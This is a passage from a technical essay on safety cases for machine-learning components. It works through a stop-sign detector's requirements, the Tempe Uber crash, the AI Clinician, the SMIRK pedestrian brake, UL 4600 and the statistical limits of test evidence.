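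average precision = 1 × 0.92 + 0 × 0.08 = 0.92

The detector meets MLR1 with something to spare. But it finds the sign in only 92% of frames, so it fails SR1.

Raising MLR1 to 0.95 would only partly help. Precision can't exceed 1, so average precision can't exceed the highest recall the detector reaches, and a score of 0.95 guarantees a recall of at least 95% at some confidence threshold. But the car runs at a single threshold, which MLR1 doesn't specify. Suppose another detector finds 960 of the 1,000 signs and also reports 20 false signs in 1,000 frames of empty road. If every false sign has a lower confidence score than every real sign it detects, the false signs don't reduce its average precision. It scores 0.96 with a false-detection rate of 2%, twice what SR2 allows. A higher threshold would remove the false signs without losing any real ones, but MLR1 doesn't require it.

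SR3 is harder still, because it limits the error in metres, while MLR1 measures the overlap of boxes in pixels. Suppose a square sign 75 metres away appears 20 pixels wide, and the car estimates distance from apparent width. Width is inversely proportional to distance, so the distance in metres is 1,500 divided by the width in pixels. If the detector draws a 22-pixel square box around the sign, the car places it at 68 metres, almost 7 metres too close. The overlap ratio is 20²/22², or 0.83, so the detection counts as correct under the usual limit of 0.5. Even a 28-pixel box would pass, though it would place the sign at 54 metres. To keep the error within 1.2 metres, the width would have to be accurate to about a third of a pixel.

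The same limit is strict for sideways errors. A 20-pixel box that sits 6 pixels too far to the right is off by less than a third of the sign's width, and its overlap ratio is 0.54. Overlap therefore checks sideways position reasonably well but barely checks distance. A car could measure distance with another sensor, but then the detector could no longer meet SR3 alone.

Paterson and colleagues want the safety case author to connect the two measures by showing that an overlap bad enough to break MLR1 also breaks SR3. As worded, this is backwards. The author needs to show that any box that breaks SR3 also breaks MLR1, since otherwise passing MLR1 is no evidence for SR3. They also write that a single value can rarely define a safe level of performance and that developers must consider several metrics, but their own example uses a single value. Three separate requirements would avoid most of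 these problems: a minimum share of frames in which the sign is found and a maximum rate of false signs, both at the threshold used in the car, and a maximum position error in metres.

### How a weak review lets it through

In AMLAS, this mistake should show up at claim G2.3, which states that the machine learning requirements are a valid development of the safety requirements allocated to the component. The author supports the claim with the results of an expert review or a simulation, and justifies why that kind of check is enough.

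Suppose three object detection specialists meet to review MLR1, agree that 0.90 is a demanding score, and approve it. The minutes go into the safety case as the evidence for G2.3. The testers then measure 0.92 and report a pass. Nobody has done anything improper, and the argument has no visible gaps. But the specialists considered whether 0.90 was a good score, while G2.3 depends on whether a detector with that score can break SR1.

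In a better review, they would have to describe a detector that meets MLR1 and MLR2 but breaks one of SR1 to SR3. The examples above took only arithmetic, and the team could have found them before training anything.

Simulation can also miss the fault. If the simulated detector misses 8% of frames at random, and the camera takes 40 frames of each sign, the car will almost never overlook a sign completely. If the misses all fall on signs half hidden by trees, the car will drive past some of them without detecting them. Both detectors can have an average precision of 0.92, so the team has to simulate the worst detector that the requirements permit. It could also tighten the requirements by limiting how errors may be distributed, as Burton suggests, such as by setting a maximum number in a row.

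The team could still notice the 8% when it plots missed signs against false detections to choose a model. But if the later tests on the car's computer measure only average precision, the detector passes again.

### Why G2.3 can't find a missing requirement

Even an excellent review under G2.3 only compares the machine learning requirements with the safety requirements. The two-second detector would pass because the safety requirements set no time limit. AMLAS leaves such omissions to assumption A1.1, which the author doesn't have to support.

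Burton leaves the same gap. He calls an argument that the requirements are free from significant specification insufficiencies an essential part of safety assurance, but leaves it outside the scope of his paper. He does show how much a short requirement can omit. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" doesn't specify what counts as a pedestrian, the distance and degree of occlusion at which the detector must find one, or how many consecutive misclassifications the car can tolerate.

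His categories of requirement also work as a checklist. They cover the task itself, its accuracy, robustness to small changes, and the model's reported confidence. The detector has no requirement in the last category, such as that detections with a reported confidence of 0.8 be correct about 80% of the time. This could matter because, in the design Paterson and colleagues describe, each frame's result updates the car's estimate of whether a sign is present. If the car uses the reported confidence for this, an overconfident detector will distort the estimate. Average precision wouldn't reveal the problem, since it depends only on the order of the confidence scores.

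This kind of checklist helps when a component's hazards are known, but it is less likely to reveal a road user or working practice missing from the hazard analysis.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the automated driving system made of her:

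| Seconds before impact | Classification | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Assumed to be stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the car's path; plans to steer around it |
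| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the system couldn't predict where she was going. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the system assigned objects likely goals based on their class, so it expected a bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from her movement that she was crossing, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Whenever her classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions. NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

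People at Uber knew about such pedestrians. The company trained its vehicle operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered these pedestrians during automated driving. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Somebody could have written the missing requirement by asking the operators.

The braking rules are an example of a wrong requirement. The system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and the deceleration could grow by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. It therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, but only 1.2 seconds remained when it recognised the emergency. It also suppressed braking for the first second, because Uber feared false alarms, and it wouldn't brake hard merely to soften an unavoidable collision. NTSB says that the system behaved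 in accordance with its design, so it would have passed a test against that design.

The crash had causes besides the missing requirement. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software to account for pedestrians who cross between crosswalks, keep an object's history when its class changed, and brake without the earlier delay. In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

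### The AI Clinician

In Tempe the missing knowledge was available inside the company. In sepsis treatment, experts disagree about what the requirement should be. This is why scoping and requirements were the hardest stages for the AI Clinician. (The team behind the SMIRK pedestrian brake also stressed the importance of context and requirements.) There was no expert consensus and no good simulator in which to look for the limits of safe treatment. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, therefore used expert opinion and published research to define four hazardous scenarios, and counted how often doctors had acted that way in a database of intensive care patients:

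| Hazardous scenario | How often doctors did it in that situation | Weak point of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| A: low blood pressure, no vasopressors (drugs that raise it) and little or no fluid | 53.7% | No clear threshold for low blood pressure |
| B: high blood pressure, maximum vasopressors | 2.5% | No clear threshold; some patients, such as those with brain injuries, may need high pressure |
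| C: low blood pressure and low central venous pressure, no fluid | 53.8% | Venous pressure is a poor measure of how much fluid a patient has |
| D: normal blood pressure, signs of too much fluid, maximum fluid | 37.4% | The same difficulty in measuring fluid |

If doctors do something defined as unsafe in more than half of cases, they may be making a common mistake, or the definition may be wrong for many patients. Festor and colleagues found that the decisions labelled unsafe in scenario A were associated with less severe illness, and suggest that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. They also repeated their comparison over a range of blood pressure thresholds, which is sensible when nobody can state the requirement exactly. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that a single blood pressure target in sepsis is becoming hard to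 defend.

The team then retrained the system with a penalty for each unsafe decision. Such decisions fell from 20,079 to 18,929 among 984,269 data points, compared with 21,489 by the doctors. This is good evidence that the training made the system follow the four definitions more closely. Whether patients would be safer depends on whether the definitions are right, and the penalty makes a mistake in them more serious. A wrong requirement for the stop-sign detector lets a bad model pass its test, but here the model also learns to follow the wrong requirement. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient, and they did not intend the AI Clinician, a proof of concept, for use as it stood.

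All four definitions can miss a hazard when records are incomplete. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* points out that hospital systems can't record some of the fluid a patient loses, so software might recommend more fluid when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. Scenario D would catch this only if the recorded fluid balance and venous pressure were high.

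### The prostate cancer tool

Some hazards of the prostate cancer tool came to light only after hospitals deployed it. In one, the tool classified a cancer correctly but marked too little tissue on the map. This result would meet a requirement that covered only classification, but a pathologist who relied on the map might underestimate the extent of the cancer. The discovery led the team to re-examine the original hazard analysis, which in AMLAS means revisiting the assumptions behind stage 1.

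Jia, Verrill and colleagues explain in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* why regulatory approval isn't enough. Approval gives confidence in how the developers made a system, but new hazards can arise from where a hospital places it in the care pathway and which other systems it works with, and these are difficult to predict. Verrill also led a study of AI-assisted prostate biopsy reporting, which she says provides vital evidence for a safe roll-out alongside expert pathologists (University of Oxford, *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis*, 2026). The two findings are compatible because pathologists can correct a map that marks too little tissue if they notice the error, and somebody who knows about the hazard can train them to look for it.

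### A maturity row for requirements

PCMM has no row for the quality of safety requirements, but a scale for learned components could grade the work that went into them. The row below is an illustration in PCMM's style:

| Level | What the team has done about requirements |
|---|---|
| 0 | Listed requirements from judgement, with no stated link to hazards |
| 1 | Linked some requirements to hazards; colleagues have read them informally |
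| 2 | Linked every known hazard to a requirement; searched for components that would meet the requirements and still be unsafe; held a formal review that included the people who will operate the system |
| 3 | Had an independent group repeat the hazard analysis, using records from trials in the intended setting |

A team that had actually reached level 2 would probably have found the fault in MLR1, but only because the wording of level 2 requires a search for unsafe components. If it required only a formal review, the three specialists' meeting would satisfy it.

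The row would also have been useful in Tempe. Uber's group had no formal safety plan and no manager solely responsible for assessing the risk of testing on public roads, so an assessor would have had little reason to score it above 1. That score wouldn't have identified pedestrians as a concern, but they might have come up in the review required for level 2, which would have brought the operators and designers together.

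A high level would help less for the AI Clinician. An independent group of doctors could carefully repeat the analysis and still have no agreed threshold for low blood pressure. The approver would need to see each definition's weak points alongside the level. Otherwise, she might mistake a well-documented disagreement for a settled requirement.

The prostate tool is the hardest case for the row. A team could reach level 2 without foreseeing the hazard, because it depended partly on how a hospital would use the map. The level 3 trial might reveal it if the trial took place in the same clinical pathway and lasted long enough for someone to encounter the hazard. A team could reach the same level through a trial at a different hospital and never see the hazard, so the level has to apply to a particular context of use, and a new hospital would need a new assessment.

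The stop-sign detector would be at level 1. Its requirements were translated from three known hazards, and specialists have approved the translation, but nobody has tried to find flaws in it. The manager could ask for that before the next round of training, when rewriting MLR1 still takes almost no work.

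## From component test results to the safety of the whole system

Suppose the team replaces MLR1 with better requirements, and the detector then finds the stop sign in exactly 95% of frames. The manager still doesn't know how often the car will drive past a sign, because the car doesn't act on single frames. Say that it considers five frames of each sign and fails to react if the detector misses the sign in three or more of them. If each frame has a 5% chance of a miss regardless of the other four, the probability of failure is

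10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The terms are the probabilities of three, four and five misses. The total is about 0.12%, or one sign in 860. Now suppose the misses all coincide, so the detector finds each sign in all five frames or in none. It still misses 5% of frames, but the car fails to react to 5% of signs, or one in 20.

The failure rate could be even higher than 5%. The detector misses an average of 0.25 frames per sign, so if it always missed either three frames of a sign or none, the car would fail to react to 0.25 / 3 = 8.3% of signs. If it never missed more than two frames of the same sign, the car would always react. The same component result is therefore compatible with any failure rate from 0 to 8.3%.

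Misses tend to cluster because the cause of a miss in one frame is often still present in the next. Suppose trees partly hide one sign in 20, and the detector misses those signs in 62% of frames and all other signs in 2%. The overall miss rate is still 5%. Even if the misses on any given sign are independent, the car fails to react to about 3.6% of signs, roughly thirty times the first estimate.

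Requirements can account for this by covering sequences of frames. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives the example of requiring a correct classification in at least four of five frames. The right sequence depends on the rest of the car. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. The safety case author then needs to know how often the detector misses a car in fourteen consecutive frames, and an average miss rate gives very little information about that.

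### Working back from a target for the car

In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues illustrate the gap with two claims from an earlier safety case template. One is that the car averages no more than 89 crashes per million miles. The other is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

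Salay and colleagues fill the gap with "hazardous misperception patterns", each of which combines a driving situation with a sequence of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For the stop-sign detector, the situation could be a junction with crossing traffic, and the sequence could be three misses in five frames. Whoever writes the safety argument sets limits on how often the situation arises, how often the errors occur in it and how often a crash follows, and combines these into a limit on crashes. They then break down the error rate by conditions that affect perception, which would separate the hidden signs from the clear ones. The argument assumes that everything else in the car works as designed, and it needs a separate claim that the patterns cover all the dangerous errors.

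An engineer can also start from the hazards. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) begin with a hazard and operability study, in which experts use guide words such as "no" and "too much" to think of ways the system could deviate from its intended behaviour. They link the causes of each deviation to its consequences and draw the result as a fault tree, which shows which combinations of component failures lead to an accident. Then they set a tolerable probability for the accident and work down the tree to find how much each component may contribute to it.

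Suppose the car may overlook at most one stop sign in 100,000. Its map lacks one sign in 100, and the car overlooks a sign only if the map and the detector both fail. If those failures are independent, the detector may overlook at most one sign in 1,000. With the five-frame rule, this allows a miss rate of about 4.7% per frame if misses are independent, but only 0.1% if they all coincide. The map's failures may not be independent of the detector's either. A temporary sign at roadworks is probably missing from the map, and the detector may miss it too if it stands in an unusual place or behind a parked lorry.

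Dong and colleagues measure the learned component's reliability as the probability that it misclassifies a random input, assuming that successive inputs are independent. That assumption is reasonable for separate photographs but not for consecutive frames of the same sign. Anyone who uses this measure in a fault tree for the car therefore needs another step to convert the probability of misclassifying a frame into the probability of overlooking a sign.

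Assuming that components fail independently can greatly reduce the testing a carmaker needs. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. In the paper's simplified example, a car has three sensors and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two detect him. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. After allowing for the limited sample, Werling and colleagues estimate their failure probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail together is about 0.000011. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as much data.

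But suppose that whenever a better sensor misses a pedestrian, the worse ones do too. The probability that two sensors fail together is then 2/1002, or 0.2%, about 180 times the first estimate. The 1,000 encounters contain too few failures to show which assumption is more accurate. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, reasoning that a camera, a lidar and a radar sense the world differently, and their framework includes a separate analysis of dependent performance.

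### A complete safety case for a pedestrian brake

Published safety cases seldom contain enough data to compare the component with the system. The safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator, is an exception. Markus Borg and colleagues from Swedish industry and research institutes built SMIRK in a two-year project and published the code, the data and all 34 AMLAS documents. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, whose journal version appeared in 2023, describes the work as the first complete application of AMLAS independent of the method's authors.

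The team chose a very narrow operational design domain, but the safety case was still large. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

SMIRK works in four steps:

1. A radar detects an object and calculates that the car will hit it in less than four seconds.
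2. A YOLO detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. An anomaly detector compares that part of the image with the training data, and a few rules check that the result is physically plausible.
4. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike those in training. The detector is meant to prevent ghost braking, in which the car brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian. The hazard analysis treated ghost braking as very hard to control because the driver has no chance to counteract it, and a missed pedestrian as easier to control because the driver can still brake.

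A separate company led the verification, using simulated figures that the developers had kept out of training. The figures were a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, along with cubes and pyramids that should not trigger the brake.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
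| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Groups of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component exceeded the limit on false positives without the anomaly detector but met every limit in the table with it, and the verifiers concluded that the component with the detector satisfied all its requirements. The detection rates look slightly worse than they are because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. The component found 99.9% of the pedestrians when run without the anomaly detector and 98.0% when run with it.

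The component passed the test for groups of five frames but did not meet the requirement as written. The requirement is that in 99% of such groups, the component misses the pedestrian in no more than one frame. That allows two or more misses in 1% of groups, but the team tested against a limit of 3% and measured 2.3%.

The misses also cluster within these groups. If misses were independent, the detector alone would miss two or more frames in about 0.002% of groups, so the observed 0.13% is about 70 times the prediction. With the anomaly detector, the observed share is about six times the prediction. Once SMIRK rejects an object as an anomaly, it keeps rejecting it in later frames, so a single false rejection of a pedestrian can last for the rest of the encounter.

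### The construction worker

Within 80 metres, the anomaly detector raised the number of misses from 210 to 2,972. All the added misses were within 50 metres, where the number rose from 165 to 2,927. (One table also gives 2,972 for 50 metres, which must be a slip, because the number of correct detections there fell by 2,762, and 165 + 2,762 = 2,927.)

The team also published results for different groups of pedestrians, here at all distances:

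| Group | Misses, detector alone | Misses with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 54 | 2,600 |
| Women | 74 | 87 |
| Children | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Men account for 92% of the added misses, and the only man in the verification data is the construction worker. His clothes are a more likely cause than his sex, because two of the three figures in the training data were men, but one such figure isn't enough to confirm this. The team had listed male road workers among the pedestrians who may appear on SMIRK's roads, so SMIRK should brake for him rather than reject him as an anomaly.

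*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* treats children as the most difficult group, mainly because the detector often misses them beyond 80 metres, and shows that it still meets the requirements for them at closer range. The paper doesn't repeat this check for the construction worker. The child appears in 30,731 images within 50 metres, and the worker went through the same set of scenarios. If he appears in about as many images, the misses added by the anomaly detector would alone put his miss rate at about 8%, over the 7% limit. The average is only 3.2% because the anomaly detector rarely rejects the woman or the child.

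The component also performs poorly on partly visible pedestrians. When a pedestrian was entering or leaving the camera's view, its recall was 0.78 with the anomaly detector and 0.84 without it. Only 1,031 of the 208,884 verification images show this, so these cases hardly affect the average. On a real road, though, the car may have to brake for someone stepping in from the side.

### Twenty-five encounters and two collisions

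The team then tested the whole brake in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. It chose them from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, would occur at least once. In all 25, SMIRK recognised the pedestrian in the first frame after the radar raised the alarm. The car still hit two of them:

| Scenario | Speed before braking | Speed at collision |
|---|---|---|
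| Pedestrian starts 20 m away and runs towards the car | 16 m/s | 15.99 m/s |
| Pedestrian starts 15 m away and walks diagonally towards the car | 11 m/s | 3.11 m/s |

Both scenarios still count as passes, because SMIRK is required to start braking when a collision is imminent. The detector worked correctly in each, so a more accurate detector would not have prevented them.

In the first collision, the pedestrian ran at 3 m/s, so the car and the pedestrian were approaching each other at 19 m/s and would meet in about a second. A car braking at 8 m/s² would lose about 8 m/s in that time, but this one lost almost no speed. The radar alarm may have come late, or the brakes may have been slow to respond. The published results don't show which, and tests of the detector on single images couldn't have revealed either problem.

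The construction worker appears in four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked for him each time. If the chance of failing to recognise him were 8% per encounter, four successes in a row would still happen about seven times in ten. The team repeated the scenarios with small random changes, and SMIRK passed them all again. But even if all 50 runs were a random sample of encounters, 50 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. The system tests therefore can't rule out the weakness that the image tests suggest.

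The team also tested the brake in 13 scenarios where a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid crossed the road, and it never braked for any of these shapes. But every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and every shape had a simple spherical one. The team acknowledges that more realistic signatures could have changed the results. In earlier work, the team also found that similar tests can give considerably different results in different simulators.

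### The team's lessons

The SMIRK team found that AMLAS works well with ISO 21448. This road vehicle standard covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as when a camera system performs too poorly in some conditions. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 analyse the risks, look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, and change the design if the risk is too high. They then test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. The team used ISO 21448 to consider sensors, algorithms and brakes together, and AMLAS to collect evidence about the learned component. Both processes are iterative, and the team could start using them after building a prototype.

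The team also learned lessons from building the component. A simulated road contains only what its developers put there, so SMIRK had few examples of things that aren't pedestrians. The pedestrian detector learned to tell people from simple shapes only after the team added images of cylinders. The anomaly detector couldn't reject the shapes when it received the whole image, because the background outweighed the object. The team therefore gave it only the part inside the pedestrian detector's bounding box.

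The team also spent a lot of time agreeing on what the test results meant. If a detector finds a pedestrian but draws the box badly, the result counts as a false positive, even though braking would be correct. The team therefore used "ghost braking" for errors in the car's braking and kept "false positive" for errors in the model's output.

Some of the difficulties were legal. Partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that could suggest liability, so the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what and added disclaimers. The team accepts that this weakens the work, because an approver needs that record to judge a reviewer's independence or competence.

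### What a rating of the component would have shown

An assessor would probably have given SMIRK's component good grades for data and testing. The team linked its data requirements to its safety requirements, checked the data automatically, had reviewers from several organisations formally inspect the specifications, and assigned verification to a separate company. A profile would have reflected this work, and it could also have shown that all the evidence came from a simulator.

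The anomaly detector would probably have raised the grade for monitoring. It stopped the brake from reacting to the shapes, but it also led to about fourteen times as many missed pedestrians within 80 metres. Whether this makes a car safer depends on whether a driver can also brake. The hazard analysis relied on an attentive driver to deal with a missed pedestrian. In a car without an attentive driver, the component would have the same grades, but a missed pedestrian would be much more dangerous.

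The safety argument was better suited to showing this, because it connected the component to the hazard analysis and to tests of the complete braking system. But the connection was incomplete, because the team took the 93% requirement for detections from an example in AMLAS and checked that SMIRK could work with it, instead of deriving the figure from a tolerable number of collisions.

### Standards that connect the two levels

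Deriving such figures is difficult even with the current standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers shortcomings in a function that works as designed. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for learned components and is meant for use with the other two. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to software that estimates a battery's state of charge. That system has no complex sensors, so the only other standard it needs is ISO 26262. The stop-sign detector would need all three.

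ISO/PAS 8800 connects the levels by allocating safety requirements from the vehicle to the AI system. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers should derive detailed requirements from these allocated requirements, the range of inputs, safety analyses of the AI system, and shortcomings found during operation. A finding like the one about the construction worker should therefore lead to a new requirement.

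Werling and colleagues argue that the standards leave a gap for cars that don't rely on an attentive driver. ISO 21448 suggests breaking down the tolerable risk of the whole vehicle into performance figures for its components, but is vague about how to do it. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done. Their method simulates the car in hazardous scenarios, using measured uncertainties for its sensors and surroundings, and estimates the remaining risk. It needs much more data and analysis than a table of requirements, but it lets engineers vary an assumption about dependent failures and see how much the result changes.

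*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines the use of language models in vehicles and builds a safety argument about delayed steering. It finds that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are still incomplete for this use.

The University of York has also published SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), which is one level above AMLAS and provides a process and argument patterns for the safety case of the whole autonomous system. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which proposes building a vehicle's safety argument from its requirements, cites SACE alongside the ISO standards. Someone who uses SACE with AMLAS can argue for assumption A1.1 in the system's safety case instead of leaving it unsupported.

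For the stop-sign detector, that argument would have to include the five-frame rule and the reason for choosing it. Besides the average miss rate, the detector's team would then have to report how often the detector misses the same sign three or more times, with separate figures for hidden signs, heavy rain and night.

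## UL 4600 and surprises after deployment

The detector's team can measure how often it misses three frames of the same sign, but only in the conditions it tests. Once thousands of cars are on the road, they will encounter weather and signs that the tests did not include. UL 4600 therefore requires the company to keep checking its safety case against events on the road.

### How the standard works

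UL 4600 applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. The company writes a safety case for the whole vehicle and for anything else its safety depends on, such as maintenance or roadside infrastructure. The standard lists the topics the case must address. According to UL, the publisher, these include risk analysis, testing, data integrity and the vehicle's life cycle. The topics are broken down into "prompt elements", more detailed points for the team to consider. The scope statement in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) states that these lists are not exhaustive and that teams are expected to add their own points. It calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

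For the stop-sign detector, the relevant claim is that perception works acceptably. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the voting draft of UL 4600 called for at least two measurements to support this claim, the rates of missed objects and false detections. These correspond to SR1 and SR2, but UL 4600 doesn't set a limit for either rate.

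UL 4600 also sets no acceptable level of risk for the vehicle and no minimum number of test miles. The company must instead argue that its combination of analysis, simulation, closed-course tests and road tests is good enough, both for the first vehicle and for each software update (UL, 2023). *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 defines "safe" by reference to the safety case, so the company that writes the case also decides what "safe" means. US regulators don't yet supply a figure. In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced that it would fund a three-year project to gather data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

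UL 4600 also requires an independent assessor. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, explains that experts within the development team judge whether the technical content is right. The independent assessor, who may work for the same company, mainly checks that the safety case is complete and that its parts can be traced to each other. The assessor then reports how far the case conforms to the standard. The company doesn't have to publish the case, so an outsider who reads that a vehicle conforms to UL 4600 learns that someone checked the argument's coverage, but not how much risk the company accepted.

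The first edition of UL 4600 came out in April 2020. The second, in March 2022, revised the requirements on safety cases, hazards, assessment, sensors and object tracking, according to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022). The third and current edition dates from 17 March 2023. It adds material on autonomous trucks and requirements on how a vehicle behaves after an incident, and it defines one preferred form of safety performance indicator more precisely.

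### From a claim to a breach and back

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold whose breach shows that a claim in the safety case is false or in doubt. UL 4600 requires companies to use such indicators with data from the fleet, as *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes. For the detector, with invented figures, the process could go like this:

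1. Claim. The safety case says that the detector overlooks at most one stop sign in 1,000, where overlooking a sign means missing it in at least three of five frames.
2. Indicator. A car can't count signs it never noticed, so the team compares the detector's output with a map of known signs. The fleet passes 20,000 mapped signs a week, so the claim allows an average of 20 overlooked signs. The team sets the threshold at 30, which a detector that only just meets the claim would reach by chance in about 2% of weeks.
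3. Breach. In one week of January the fleet overlooks 57 signs.
4. Diagnosis. Engineers look at the frames and find that 41 of the 57 come from two mornings when wet snow stuck to the signs. MLR2 covers rain, fog and signs that are up to half hidden, but it doesn't mention snow, and these signs were almost completely white.
5. Changed argument. The claim that MLR2 covers the conditions on the road was wrong. The team can remove snow from the operational design domain, but must then show that the car recognises snow and stops driving in it. Alternatively, it can add snow to MLR2, collect images, retrain the detector, and repeat the verification and deployment stages of AMLAS.

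Mean average precision is an ordinary performance metric. The team wants it to be high, but a fall from 0.93 to 0.92 does not contradict the safety case as long as the minimum in MLR1 is 0.90. The weekly count of overlooked signs would also be an ordinary metric if it only appeared on a dashboard. It is a safety performance indicator because the team has tied it to a claim and decided in advance which value puts that claim in doubt.

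Even a well-chosen indicator can miss part of the claim. A temporary stop sign at roadworks isn't on the map, so the detector could overlook every such sign without raising the count. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* discusses how a company can tell whether its indicators cover the safety case sufficiently, and proposes "meta-SPIs" to check the indicators themselves. A meta-SPI for the detector could be the number of overlooked signs that passengers or the police reported but the fleet's own monitoring missed.

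### What a clean test record proves

The team would naturally prefer to find the snow problem before selling any cars. Tests can find common problems, but simple arithmetic limits what they can show about rare ones. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

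(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the car passes 300 signs without overlooking one, the team can say with 95% confidence that it overlooks fewer than about one in 100. The team needs 3,000 signs without a miss to support a claim of one in 1,000, and 300,000 for the target of one in 100,000 that applied to the whole car.

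The same bound applies per mile. Road crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million vehicle miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, its maker needs about 300 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles. In an October 2025 notice, NHTSA said that Waymo, which runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis, was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, 300 million miles would take almost three years, and test fleets before a first release are much smaller.

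The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout. If the maker updates the software every few weeks, the miles driven before an update are only indirect evidence about the car after it. Bayesian methods can give earlier evidence some weight, but someone has to decide how much.

### A large stock of rare surprises

If only a few kinds of surprise existed, the team could find and fix them one by one. The prospects are much worse if there are thousands of kinds, each of them very rare. Imagine two cars that are equally dangerous at the start of testing:

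| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 10,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 100,000 miles | 100 million miles |
| Some surprise occurs once in | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
| Kinds seen in a million test miles | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| After fixing those, a surprise occurs once in | Almost never | About 10,100 miles |

The same million miles of testing makes Car A nearly free of surprises but improves Car B by only 1%. Nobody knows exactly which one a real car resembles, but a company can look at its incident reports. If most of them describe something new, the car is more like B, and the company should expect more surprises however many it has already fixed. The safety case then needs an argument about what the car does in situations its software can't interpret.

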